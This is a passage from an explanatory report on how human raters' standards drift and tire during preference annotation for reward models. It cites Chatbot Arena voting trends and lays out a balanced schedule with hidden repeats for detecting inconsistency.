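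Recruiting more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove it either, and would add less information than recruiting the same number of independent raters. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Because of this correlation, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

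All these values are illustrative, and the audit has not yet produced any data on raters. Its planned pilot would collect answers to 200 prompts from three versions of one open language model and measure features such as how early an answer offers comfort. That would test the measuring method but not the effect of strain on raters. Evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, and there is little about people who compare answers. The most direct test is to measure whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. An expert project can easily record what this test needs, which is who gave each verdict, when, and after which other items.

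### Rising standards over months

Standards can also change over months. On Chatbot Arena, visitors can vote that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that developers had published as fixed versions, so the models themselves did not change. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

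Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations.

| Possible cause | Votes examined | Monthly rise |
|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Easy English requests with a single turn | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Pairs of models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to the website | Trends within the periods between page changes | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
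| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |

The rise remained in every case. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote by 1.25 points for each month later they joined, so practice on the site can't fully explain the rise. Voters also didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. The most likely cause is that people had got used to better AI, although the data can't show whether they raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

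The vote log also contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical answers. It identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. Arena's voters are members of the public, and specialists with a professional standard to apply may drift less.

Choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that named a winner, with no trend. Its share was less stable in earlier months, falling by as much as 9.4 points from its May 2023 level before partly recovering, though few people voted then and they compared few models.

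This drift does little direct harm to a reward model trained only on comparisons with a winner, but it reduces the number of those comparisons. If experts drifted at Arena's rate, about 17 of every 100 comparisons would end without a winner at the start of a project and about 38 a year later. The later data would then contain fewer comparisons between weak answers, from which the model learns to tell bad answers from worse ones. Chen and colleagues suggest asking annotators to always pick a winner and to judge separately whether each answer is acceptable.

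Measuring drift in the acceptability judgements requires a fixed reference. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. An expert project could include a few unchanged pairs of documents in every round and compare the results for other pairs with the results for these.

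### A schedule for 60 pairs

Suppose one expert compares 60 pairs of reports, 20 on each of three topics. Each pair has one report from model A and one from model B, and each comparison takes 20 minutes. Twelve hidden repeats bring the total to 72 comparisons, or 24 hours, which the expert can spread over six days of four hours.

| Day | New pairs | Repeats of pairs from day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
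| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 |

1. Divide each day into two blocks of six comparisons, with a break between them. The expert can take other breaks, but only between pairs.
2. Put two pairs from each topic in every block, so that no topic falls mainly in the last hour. If there are more than two models, spread them in the same way.
3. In each block, show model A first for one pair from each topic and model B first for the other.
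4. Shuffle the order within each block, and keep pairs that share a document apart.
5. Repeat six of the day 1 pairs on days 2 and 3 and the other six on days 5 and 6, without marking them as repeats.

A second expert should get the same pairs in a different order. In English breast screening, both specialists normally read a batch in the same order, so a lapse late in the batch could affect the same women twice. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes the protocol for a trial in which the two specialists read the batch in different orders. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that this made no difference in short sessions, but varying the order adds no work to a project.

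Spreading the topics across the session doesn't stop the expert from getting tired, but it keeps the reward model from treating the effect of fatigue as a preference about one topic. Suppose that in the last third of the work, the expert picks the shorter of two equally good reports 65% of the time, up from 50% earlier. If the pairs about contracts make up that last third, the reward model learns a bonus of log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for shorter reports on contracts and none for shorter reports on other topics. If the topics are spread evenly, the expert picks the shorter report 55% of the time on each, and the model learns a bonus of 0.20 for every topic.

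### What the repeats can detect

Hidden repeats show whether the expert judges the same pair the same way again. Early repeats mainly measure ordinary inconsistency, while late ones also measure any drift. With only 12 repeats, keeping the two items in their original positions is better than swapping them in half the repeats to test position bias as well.

Twelve repeats give a very rough estimate of retest agreement. If the expert gives the same verdict on nine of them, agreement is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 91%. Comparing early with late repeats is even harder. Even if all six early repeats matched and only two of the six late ones did, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Reliably detecting a fall from 85% to 70% would take about 120 early and 120 late repeats, or 80 hours of work.

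The direction of label changes can also reveal drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. They kept their label on 61 and 67 of the repeats. The first annotator changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second changed to it twice and never away. Neither result differed significantly from an even split under McNemar's test, which compares the two directions. The test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level.

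Yet the second annotator had probably started labelling differently. On comparable passages, "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The full set of labels can therefore reveal a shift that doesn't show up in the repeats. Random order makes the first 30 new pairs comparable with the last 30, so an expert project can likewise check whether the rate at which the longer report or the second position won differs between them. With so few pairs, however, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points.

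These checks will only catch a breakdown, like that of the crowd worker whose judgments collapsed after 120 images. Another sign of a breakdown, which can be spotted without repeats, is a long run of choices on the same side. Because the positions are random, an attentive expert's choices should switch between left and right about as often as coin tosses switch between heads and tails. A run of ten or more on the same side occurs by chance in only about 6% of 72-comparison schedules, so it is a good reason to ask the expert how the work is going.
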